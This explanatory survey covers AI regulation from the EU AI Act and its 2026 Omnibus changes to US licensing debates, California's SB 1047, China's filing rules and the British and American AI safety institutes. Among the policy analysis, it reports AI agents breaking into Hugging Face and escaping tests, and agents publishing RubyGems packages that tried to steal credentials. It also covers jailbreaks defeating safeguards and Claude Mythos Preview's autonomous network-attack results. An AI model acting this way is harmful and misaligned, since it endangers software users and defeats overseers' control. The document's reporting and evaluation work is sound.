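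In 2015 Altman wanted safeguards for projects that passed a certain checkpoint, but he didn't say where it should be. The Act sets a threshold for training computation, though there is no evidence that its drafters took the idea from him. The threshold is easy to apply, but as training methods improve, developers will be able to build equally capable models without reaching it. Models can also become more capable by spending longer on each answer, which doesn't add to the training computation. The Commission can change the threshold, but until it does, it has to find dangerous models below it by other means.

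### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. The duties for systems in the eight listed areas will start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers explained that the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities they needed.

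The rules that define a high-risk system are already law, but they also start on the later dates. So in December 2026 no system is legally high-risk, and nobody yet has to carry out a conformity assessment or a fundamental rights impact assessment under the Act.

A maker that lawfully sells at least one unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. If the Dublin company had released its program in November 2027, it could have sold that version to private employers indefinitely. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption matters less for software that changes often, but companies and regulators will probably argue over which updates are significant.

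The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery from the Act's main rules to a separate machinery law. The Commission must write equivalent requirements under that law by August 2028. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes this change to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the companies Siemens and ASML.

Other changes made the Act stricter. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that make sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The second kind includes "nudification" apps, which make clothed people in photographs appear naked. A maker breaks the ban if it designed its system to make such images, or if users could foreseeably and repeatedly obtain them without much technical work and the maker has not taken reasonable precautions. Lawmakers added the ban after users of Grok, xAI's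 chatbot, had produced large numbers of such images. Tutt had shown that Congress strengthened the FDA only after disasters. Here too, a scandal led to a new rule within a year, while the rules meant to prevent less visible harm were behind schedule.

The AI Office gained new powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Its officials may enter a company's premises, copy records and question staff, but they may enter only premises inside the EU, and most leading developers do their main work in the United States.

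### Enforcement so far

Until August 2026, the Commission relied on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. In IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesperson said the AI Office would ensure it got access to Claude Mythos, if needed, once its powers began. Anthropic had just turned down a meeting about the model with members of Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

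The Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their makers up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The evaluation unit in its AI Office had only 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), although Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the office.

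On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to makers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, whose firm represents such companies in the EU, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* as more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Mätzler says the office expected the companies to have worked out which rules applied to them and prepared their documents. Makers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

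The hacking incidents of 2026 are the first hard test of the Act. The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic in July, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By October it was investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

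It is unclear whether the break-in at Hugging Face counts as a "serious incident" that developers must report, because lawmakers added the rules on AI models to a text about AI systems. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the definition covers events such as deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. "Property" probably means physical objects, which might exclude the break-in. The Commission's guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind a court.

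It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that a company has never put on the EU market. The main model in the break-in was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released during the incident, was also involved, so LawAI thinks the Act probably covers the whole event.

OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, but 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. OpenAI did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords or other credentials. As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not yet fined anyone under the Act.

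National enforcement started more slowly. By March 2026, only eight countries had told the Commission their contact point for supervising AI systems, although the deadline was August 2025. Some of the prohibitions and disclosure rules therefore took effect with nobody clearly in charge of enforcing them.

### Too heavy or too light

Companies' strongest complaint is that makers had to prepare for the high-risk duties without the standards that would show how to meet them. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Lawmakers later conceded that delays in issuing standards and setting up authorities had made the burden heavier than expected.

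The cost of compliance is harder to judge. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) estimated it at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, which together come to 5% to 9% of the system's value. But a study for the Commission estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000. A large manufacturer already has one, but a start-up may not. The Act therefore risks favouring large companies, although the Omnibus tries to limit this by letting more small companies use simpler procedures.

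The argument that the Act is too light begins with self-assessment. In the CV example, the company that profits from selling the program also decides whether it is fair. Employers likewise judged for themselves whether New York's hiring law applied to them, and outsiders could not check. The AI Act is better on this point because a maker that claims an exemption from the high-risk category must write down its reasons and register the system. The Commission proposed dropping that registration duty, but the Omnibus kept a shorter version of it.

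Self-assessment can work if makers expect inspectors to catch violations. The Dublin company has sales of €10 million, so the largest fine for most breaches would be €300,000. If it had a one-in-fifty chance each year of being fined that much, the expected cost would be €6,000 a year. The company has other reasons to comply, because careful customers may ask for evidence and the authority can order the program off the market. But without more inspections, the fine alone would not persuade a company that cared only about money to comply.

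Outside assessment can also fail. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French breast implant maker that was secretly filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. The assessors had concentrated on the company's paperwork, and the French authorities uncovered the fraud only in 2010. A public agency that tested the implants might have done better, but it would have needed far more staff than the AI Office has.

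The two complaints are compatible, because the paperwork may burden honest companies without exposing dishonest ones. The Omnibus mainly addressed the first complaint. To address the second, the Commission can already require outside assessment in the other seven areas without a new Act, provided neither Parliament nor the national governments object. Before doing so, it must consider whether there are enough notified bodies and how well self-assessment works, and it will have little evidence about self-assessment until companies start assessing their systems in 2027.

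## 2023–2024: licensing returns after ChatGPT

Tutt first circulated his plan for an "FDA for algorithms" in 2016, but Congress did not take it up. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made senators more interested in the idea, and in May 2023 they heard proposals to require a government licence before anyone could release a powerful AI model. This would be stricter than the EU's AI Act, which European lawmakers were still negotiating at the time and which will let most makers of high-risk systems check their own work.

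### From a law article to the Senate

Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the hearing on 16 May with a recorded warning about technology outpacing regulation (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). ChatGPT wrote the words, and another program read them in a copy of his voice.

Altman proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023). Under his plan, the agency could revoke licences. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, including one for whether they could copy themselves onto outside computers, and independent experts would audit the results. Gary Marcus, who had earlier called for a "CERN for AI", compared the regulator he wanted to the FDA, the Associated Press (2023) reported. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both men and wanted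 rules for particular uses of AI, as in the EU's draft law, rather than for the technology itself.

Senators from both parties supported the idea of an agency, including Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

There is no good evidence that the witnesses took the idea from Tutt. Altman had asked for a regulator in 2015, before Tutt wrote, and the FDA is an obvious comparison for anyone who wants tests before sale. Scholars who later studied the proposals cited Tutt's article as a forerunner, but this shows only that the plans are similar.

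In September 2023 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the subcommittee, announced a framework for a law. An independent body would license companies that wanted to release advanced general-purpose models or AI for high-risk uses. To get a licence, a company would have to describe its models, manage their risks, test them before release, report harmful incidents and submit to audits. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* reports that the framework would also let people sue AI companies for harms such as breaches of privacy. The proposed body would license companies, whereas Tutt wanted officials to approve each product.

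Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), but Congress never voted on one. In September 2025 he and Hawley introduced a different bill, which would require the Department of Energy to test developers' most advanced models before release. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Altman had changed his mind by then, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". A 2026 presidential order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

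### How approval would work for a general model

The most detailed plan came from Britain. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew on interviews with 20 experts to work out how the FDA's methods for its riskiest medical devices might apply to models such as GPT-4. A developer would go through roughly these steps:

1. Before a large training run, it tells the regulator what it plans to train and what precautions it will take.
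2. It documents the training data and the main design decisions as it makes them.
3. It tests the model, pays outside auditors to test it too, and lets a limited group try it under supervision.
4. It submits all the results to the regulator, which decides whether the model may go on general release.
5. After release it reports incidents, including near misses, and must restrict or withdraw the model if serious harm appears.

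A company that wanted to use the approved model in a critical setting, such as an electricity grid, would need a second approval from the regulator for that sector.

Before a trial, the FDA and the company often agree on an endpoint, the result that will count as success. For a general model, an endpoint might be that novices who use it do no better at planning a dangerous virus experiment than novices with a search engine. Few such tests existed in 2023, so the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that the regulator at first ask mainly for openness and exploratory evidence, and set firm thresholds as it learned.

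An approval rule would require the developer to show that a model is safe, rather than requiring a government that wants to stop a release to show that it is dangerous. This burden of proof would matter more than any single test because it decides the outcome whenever the evidence is unclear, as it was with Anthropic's biology tests. A strict regulator would have to keep a model with unclear results off the market, although it might be harmless.

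Checks after release are a poor substitute for approval beforehand, even for medicines. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, cites a study of drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) found that the FDA's power is greatest just before a product goes on sale and drops sharply afterwards. Companies cooperate before the sale because they cannot earn anything from the product until the agency approves it.

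AI Now took no position on whether the US needed a new agency. It thought the FDA's methods suited finished applications much better than general models, because nobody can list in advance all the harms a general model might cause. It also pointed out that the FDA asks whether a drug works, while AI policymakers have mostly asked whether a system is dangerous. A hiring program that harms nobody but picks staff no better than chance would pass a safety test, even though the employer had wasted its money on it.

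### When approval works

*Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) defines approval regulation as the combined power to make a company run experiments and to decide from the results whether the company may sell its product. Because the regulator usually demands more evidence than the company would want for itself, the company does more research than it otherwise would.

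On Carpenter's account this works for medicines because of several conditions that people rarely notice:

- The product is a definite thing, usually a molecule, that stays the same from one patient to the next.
- Officials know which companies make new drugs and can see when they run a trial.
- Doctors know most of what can go wrong and can count how often it does.
- Few enough companies work on each disease for officials to keep track of them.

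The third condition is the hardest for AI to meet. In the simplest insurance model, expected harm is the number of accidents multiplied by their average cost. Suppose a drug damages the liver of two patients in 10,000, at a cost of $500,000 each. If a million people take it, the regulator can expect 200 cases and $100 million of harm, and can compare that with the benefits. Nobody has observed how often an AI model would help someone start a pandemic, or how much that would cost. Carpenter suggests that regulators begin with "speculative pathology", describing possible disasters in detail, as armies do in war games, before trying to estimate their probabilities. He warns against banning a model just because someone can imagine a terrible outcome.

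AI also fits the first condition badly. Developers can adapt an existing model cheaply, and the regulator would have to decide which adaptations count as new products. It would have no time to examine any of them properly if it counted too many, and dangerous versions would escape review if it counted too few.

The other two conditions will probably hold only if training the best models stays too expensive for small laboratories. Carpenter would therefore start with registration and incident reports, and add approval later if officials learn enough. The FDA began this way, with a founding law in 1906 that let officials remove medicines already on sale. They gained the power to review new drugs only in 1938.

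Carpenter acknowledges a weakness in the analogy. The FDA learned from disasters such as thalidomide, but a regulator may have no chance to apply the lessons of an AI catastrophe.

### Four tools compared

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford University examined whether the government could carry out four of the main proposals.

| Tool | What officials would have to do | Main difficulties |
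|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Decide what companies must reveal, and verify it | Some of the information is impossible to collect, and agencies lack the staff to check the rest |
| Registration | Keep a list of models above some threshold | A model's size is a poor guide to its risk, and there may be too many models |
| Licensing | Set a standard, judge each application, and catch unlicensed developers | A general model has no single use to test, and developers change it often |
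| Auditing | Set common tests and supervise the auditors | Good audits are expensive, and auditors may not be independent |

Even registration often fails in practice. US law requires companies to record the results of many clinical trials in a public database, but one investigation found that almost 55% of the trials it sampled did not comply, and officials had been reluctant to punish anyone. The number of AI models could also make registration difficult, since Hugging Face alone already hosted more than 120,000 in 2023. Companies also design products to fall just below regulatory thresholds, as Nvidia did with a slower chip after the United States banned exports of powerful chips to China.

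Licensing has all these problems and others of its own. A crash test imitates a typical road accident, but a model that writes poems, code and legal advice has no typical use to imitate. Updates are also hard to license. Developers will delay repairs if every change needs a new licence, but if no change needs one, the model in use may soon be a different product from the one approved. For medical AI, the FDA partly solves this by approving a plan for future changes along with the device. That works when officials can foresee the changes, as they often can for a program that reads X-rays.

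Guha and colleagues also doubted that licences for language models would do much against biological weapons. In an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chatbots had taken no more than an hour to name possible pandemic viruses and ways to obtain them. Guha and colleagues noted that much of this information was on Wikipedia and suggested that tighter control of laboratories and suppliers might help more. Their objection was a good one for the models of 2023, but it is weaker now that developers think their models may give real help with such weapons and have added special protections. Control of suppliers would be useful in either case.

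They advised Congress to begin with compulsory incident reports and public supervision of private auditors, and not to create a single AI super-agency.

### Arguments over licensing

In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, Thierer and Neil Chilson warned that leading companies would help write the rules and use them to burden their rivals. If approval cost $20 million, it would add 2% to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to develop, but use up half the money of a start-up with $40 million. For comparison, one study put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $985 million, though most of that pays for research and trials.

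Altman answered that scrutiny should fall mainly on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own, according to GeekWire's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023). A high threshold would spare start-ups, at least until cheaper training methods let them build dangerous models too. But whatever the threshold, a regulator would have some reason to welcome the concentration that R Street feared because, on Carpenter's analysis, approval works best in an industry with few companies.

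Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights, or trained parameters, anyone can download and change. A cautious regulator would therefore ask whether such a model stayed safe after someone removed its safeguards. Few highly capable models could pass that test, so a licensing requirement might amount to a ban on publishing them. Supporters of licensing can reply that a model is dangerous if a cheap modification can make it so. Critics answer that outside researchers find many flaws by studying open models, and that Americans could still download foreign ones. Both arguments have merit, so the case for restricting an open model depends on how much it adds to what criminals can already do.

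**Free speech.** Thierer and Chilson argued that if computer code is speech, algorithms are too. American courts are especially hostile to rules that require permission before someone speaks. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled against the government's licensing system for exports of encryption code, but it withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, leaving the question open. Other courts have let the government regulate what code does, as distinct from the ideas it expresses. A licence that depended on whether a model could help make nerve gas would probably be easier to defend than one that depended on whether it spread political falsehoods. AI Now thought a rule triggered by a sale might also be safer than one triggered by marketing, as drug rules are. No US court has ruled on a licence for AI models, because Congress has never required one.

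Developers have no test for whether a model is safe. They can test for known faults, but can easily miss rare ones. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000 requests of a certain kind, a test with 1,000 such requests would find nothing about 90% of the time. If the public then made a million such requests a day, the model would give about 100 dangerous answers. More tests would help find this fault, but not one that nobody had thought of.

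Carpenter notes that the FDA faces a milder version of the problem. It often approves cancer drugs because they shrink tumours, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. An AI regulator might similarly measure how easily testers can get around a model's safeguards. But researchers know at least roughly how tumours relate to deaths, and they don't yet know how broken safeguards relate to catastrophes. Until they do, an agency could make developers test and disclose more, but its approval would not mean that a model was safe.

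### California's SB 1047

With Congress deadlocked, the debate moved to California, where many leading AI companies are based. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Later versions covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

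Even the first version was weaker than a licence. Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out dangerous abilities. If it could not, it had to take precautions, including a way to shut the model down. A new state office would receive the developer's yearly certificates but had no power to refuse permission. Legislators then weakened the office further:

| Version | Regulator | Its role |
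|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | A new Frontier Model Division | Receive yearly certificates, which developers signed under penalty of perjury, and issue guidance |
| July 2024 | The same division, under a five-member board | Much the same, with the board supervising |
| August 2024 | A nine-member board inside an existing agency, with no division | Approve rules on audits and on which models the law covers |

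The August changes, which followed criticism from Anthropic and others, removed the threat of perjury charges and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence. The attorney general would no longer have been able to seek penalties for careless practices before they caused harm or an imminent threat. Developers would still have had to publish a safety plan, hire an outside auditor each year from 2026, and report incidents within 72 hours.

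Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk and Bengio supported it. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several members of Congress opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. This was consistent with Altman's testimony, but by then a federal law was unlikely.

The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and so might give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He also complained that it applied regardless of whether a company used a model for something risky.

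Newsom's first reason applied to any threshold based on computing power, but it was a better argument for changing the threshold, which the bill would have let the state do, than for having no law. In his second reason, he repeated Montgomery's case for regulating uses. That approach works well for hiring and lending but does much less about a model that a criminal can use for any purpose, which was the danger Wiener had in mind. In 2025 California passed a narrower law that relies mainly on disclosure.

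### China's filing system

China did begin requiring permission before release when its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it offers the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people, which almost any chatbot could do. The procedure is formally a filing, but in practice a company cannot launch until officials accept it. Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, was one of the first services officials accepted, and Baidu opened it to everyone on 31 August.

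A technical standard of February 2024 sets out what companies must test. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state or damage national unity. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The standard gives exact pass marks:

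- Staff check at least 4,000 samples of the training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- The model answers at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model refuses at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse.
- It refuses no more than 5% of the questions it ought to answer, which include questions about China's political system and history.

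The company can do this testing itself or hire someone to do it. It submits the results to the regulator's provincial office, which passes them to the national one. Officials also put questions to the models. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that many of these questions concerned politics and President Xi Jinping.

By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services, and by November 2025 more than 600. Several hundred more applications, built on models that had already passed, went through a simpler local procedure. These numbers are evidence against the claim that requiring approval before release must halt an AI industry. Chinese companies also continued to produce strong models, such as DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025.

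However, the Chinese system is less strict than a Western licence would be, because it lets a laboratory train a model of any size without permission. It covers services for the public in China, and exempts research, internal use and services for foreigners. Altman, by contrast, wanted to license the "effort" itself, and the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted developers to notify the regulator before training began.

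The Western proposals aimed mainly to prevent accidents, discrimination and catastrophic misuse. The Chinese standard also covers discrimination, but it puts political content first. It mentions models that might deceive people or copy themselves but sets no pass mark for either. A 90% pass mark suits its main aim of controlling political content, because a censor can tolerate a few bad answers and punish the company later. The same pass mark would be useless for stopping a model from helping someone build a weapon, because a single good set of instructions might be enough.

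China has avoided the question that troubled Carpenter. Its officials can say exactly what an acceptable answer is because the government decides which opinions are acceptable. An American agency that applied the same test would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. The Chinese regulator publishes lists of the services it has accepted but not those it has rejected, so outsiders cannot tell how often it refuses.

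## 2023–2026: AI safety institutes

In late 2023 the British and American governments each set up an AI safety institute to develop tests for AI models and run them on companies' newest ones. A regulator needs tests it trusts before it can sensibly license models, and few existed at the time. Neither institute could stop a release. Britain had earlier set up a weaker body, which gave advice but did not test models.

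### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation began work in 2018 as a milder version of Mulgan's machine intelligence commission. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018) gave it the job of looking for gaps in the rules on data and AI, setting out good practice, and advising ministers on what to change. Its chair, Roger Taylor, had to agree each year's work with a minister. He told a House of Commons committee in February 2019 that the centre had £2.5 million for the next 12 months.

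Respondents to the government's consultation generally agreed that the centre should not become a regulator. Ministers intended to give it a basis in law, which would have made the centre harder for a later minister to redirect or close. Some respondents wanted it to have a legal power to request information. Taylor said Parliament had no time for such a law before 2020, Research Professional News reported. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the government on ethics, later urged ministers to go ahead, according to Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”*.

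Ministers then changed their minds. In September 2021 John Whittingdale, the minister for media and data, told Parliament that he had no plans for a law and that the centre would not report to Parliament separately from its department (*Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2021). The centre had been meant to tell ministers where their rules fell short, but its main job would now be to put the government's data and AI policy into practice.

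The government closed the centre's advisory board in September 2023 without announcing it. A former member told Recorded Future News that the government "weren't invested in what we were doing", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board*. Four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state had held office since the board's appointment. The centre had written a standard for public bodies to disclose their algorithms, but few of them adopted it, and the government did not promote it in its 2023 policy paper on AI.

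The centre became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in February 2024. Less than a year later, the government divided the unit's staff among three other teams, according to the unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). By then, much of the political interest had moved to the most advanced models. A new Frontier AI Taskforce had £100 million, 40 times the centre's early yearly budget. The former board member suspected that distant "existential" risks appealed to politicians partly because politicians could discuss these risks without examining how public bodies were already using AI.

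### The Bletchley summit

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies that governments should help test important models before and after release. The agreement was not legally binding.

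The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave three reasons for the government to test AI models itself. Companies tested their own models, but to no common standard. Some tests, such as those for whether a model could help with weapons, required secret knowledge that only governments had. And a government had to understand AI to write good rules for it. The third reason presents testing as preparation for regulation, although ministers set no date for regulating.

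The Biden administration announced an American institute the same week and placed it in NIST, the measurement and standards agency that Calo had considered as a host for his robotics commission. The EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* puts the institute's first budget, in March 2024, at $10 million.

The British institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, moved faster. It reported that by February 2024 it had hired 23 more researchers and begun testing unreleased models. In April it tested several models already on sale and reported that even basic "jailbreaks", requests phrased so that a model doesn't follow its rules, defeated the models' safeguards.

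In August 2024 the American institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials under President Trump renegotiated those agreements and in 2026 added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported.

### How an evaluation works

An evaluation by either body goes through roughly these steps:

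1. The company agrees to take part. The British institute relies on the understanding reached at Bletchley and on its relations with each company, and the American one on its signed agreements.
2. The company gives the testers access to a version of the model, often before the public can use it.
3. The testers set the model tasks related to a particular danger, such as hacking or biological weapons. They repeat the tasks, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. They also try to get round its safeguards.
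4. The testers tell the company what they found and may publish some of it.
5. The company decides whether to fix the problem, delay the release or go ahead anyway.

Britain's AI Safety Institute says it keeps the details of its methods confidential in case someone uses them to manipulate the results, and that it planned from the start to publish only some of its findings. The secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass. But it also means outsiders can rarely tell what a company learned from a test and then ignored.

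The trade association techUK (2024) explained to its members that the institute's tests are meant as early warnings and do not certify a system as safe or unsafe.

### The tests of Claude Mythos Preview

The British institute published unusually detailed results for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its skill at hacking. Some of the tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on these 73% of the time, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

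Each exercise tests a single skill, while a real attack may take dozens of steps across many computers. The institute therefore built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones. Taking complete control of it requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts and could process up to 100 million tokens in each. It finished the attack three times, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

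Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary computers in the simulated network, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

Both simulations were easier than many real targets because nobody was defending the networks and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once it was inside, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

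The institute later received a newer version of the same model. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The first success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

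The retest also showed that any one-off evaluation can become outdated, because a company can keep improving a model under the same name after testing ends. Scherer had wanted a judge to settle questions about changes to certified systems. The institute has no such procedure and depends on the company to supply the newer version.

Models are also becoming too capable for the tests to measure. The institute uses a set of shorter hacking tasks to estimate the longest task a model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long the task takes an expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview then completed all six of the longest tasks, which take experts between eight and 12 hours, on every attempt. The institute could no longer measure the limit of the model's ability, and it is now building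 harder simulations with active defences.

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, before the institute published its findings. The company may have seen them earlier, but there is no public evidence that they influenced its decision to restrict access. The findings were most clearly useful as a warning to possible victims. The institute advised organisations to install security updates promptly and control who could reach their systems, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published advice on using AI to find flaws.

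### The two bodies compared

The British and American bodies have similar powers but very different resources:

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Name in December 2026 | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
| Host | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | NIST, part of the Commerce Department |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | "Tiny", according to the Associated Press |
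| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10 million |
| Origin | Government decision in 2023 | Government decision in 2023 |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with the company | By agreement with the company |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

The British figures come from the AI Security Institute, which can also use publicly funded computers worth more than £1.5 billion. The equivalent US centre has about an eighth of the institute's budget, although most of the leading developers are American. Its allocation is the same as in 2024, while it now has agreements with at least five companies, up from two.

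The budget gap somewhat exaggerates the difference in what each government can do. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a centre that leads unclassified tests and works with the departments of defence, energy and homeland security and with the intelligence agencies. Those departments and agencies have far more money and can do classified work that does not appear in the centre's budget.

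### New names

Both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious security risks and would not focus on free speech or decide what counts as bias. Its research narrowed less than he implied. It still studies how reliably models behave as intended, how people could control a model that did not, and whether AI could be used to influence people's views.

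The American institute, which the Biden administration had set up to study the risks of AI, changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre continued to test whether models could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, but it also had to assess foreign systems and defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

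In September 2026 the Trump administration adopted "super intelligence" as its official name for all AI, including ordinary programs, and the centre then became CAISSI. This second change affected the vocabulary more than the work, since the remit on NIST's website still covers testing, voluntary standards and competition with other countries.

### What the Associated Press found

An Associated Press investigation, published by ABC News in November 2026 as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that CAISI had no permanent leader. Officials had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST had also served as the centre's acting director since then.

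The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had begun asking in August why it no longer released its reports on how safely AI systems performed. NIST does, however, list two newer documents under the CAISSI name, one on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do things they could not do otherwise. Both describe methods rather than how a particular company's model performed. Earlier in 2026 the centre had released assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

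The third finding concerned independence. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Their account fits an earlier one. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) repeated a report by the news site The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

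Critics feared that political appointees would soften or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought a centre close to the president might get more attention and money. Both could be right. A presidential order of June 2026 kept the administration's framework for testing models before release voluntary. The centre has a role in that framework, so officials near the president may well act on its results. But if the results stay secret, outsiders can't check whether officials acted on them.

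Britain's institute has also moved closer to the head of government. In July, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) transferred it from the science department, which was being broken up. It has not obviously become more timid. In their published letter to Burnham in November, its directors warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Stable leadership and regular publication may therefore matter more than a body's position in government. But a prime minister who disliked the institute's findings could change both, much as ministers redirected the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

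### The international network

In November 2024 the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a meeting in San Francisco. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. The members compare testing methods so that two countries do not get different results for the same model merely because they used different tasks or time limits.

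The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The new name omits "safety", as do the names of the network's two best-known members, and describes the work more accurately. According to NIST, the network has published a list of key practices and open questions in measuring AI. The network has no inspectors, cannot demand access to a model and does not decide whether one is safe.

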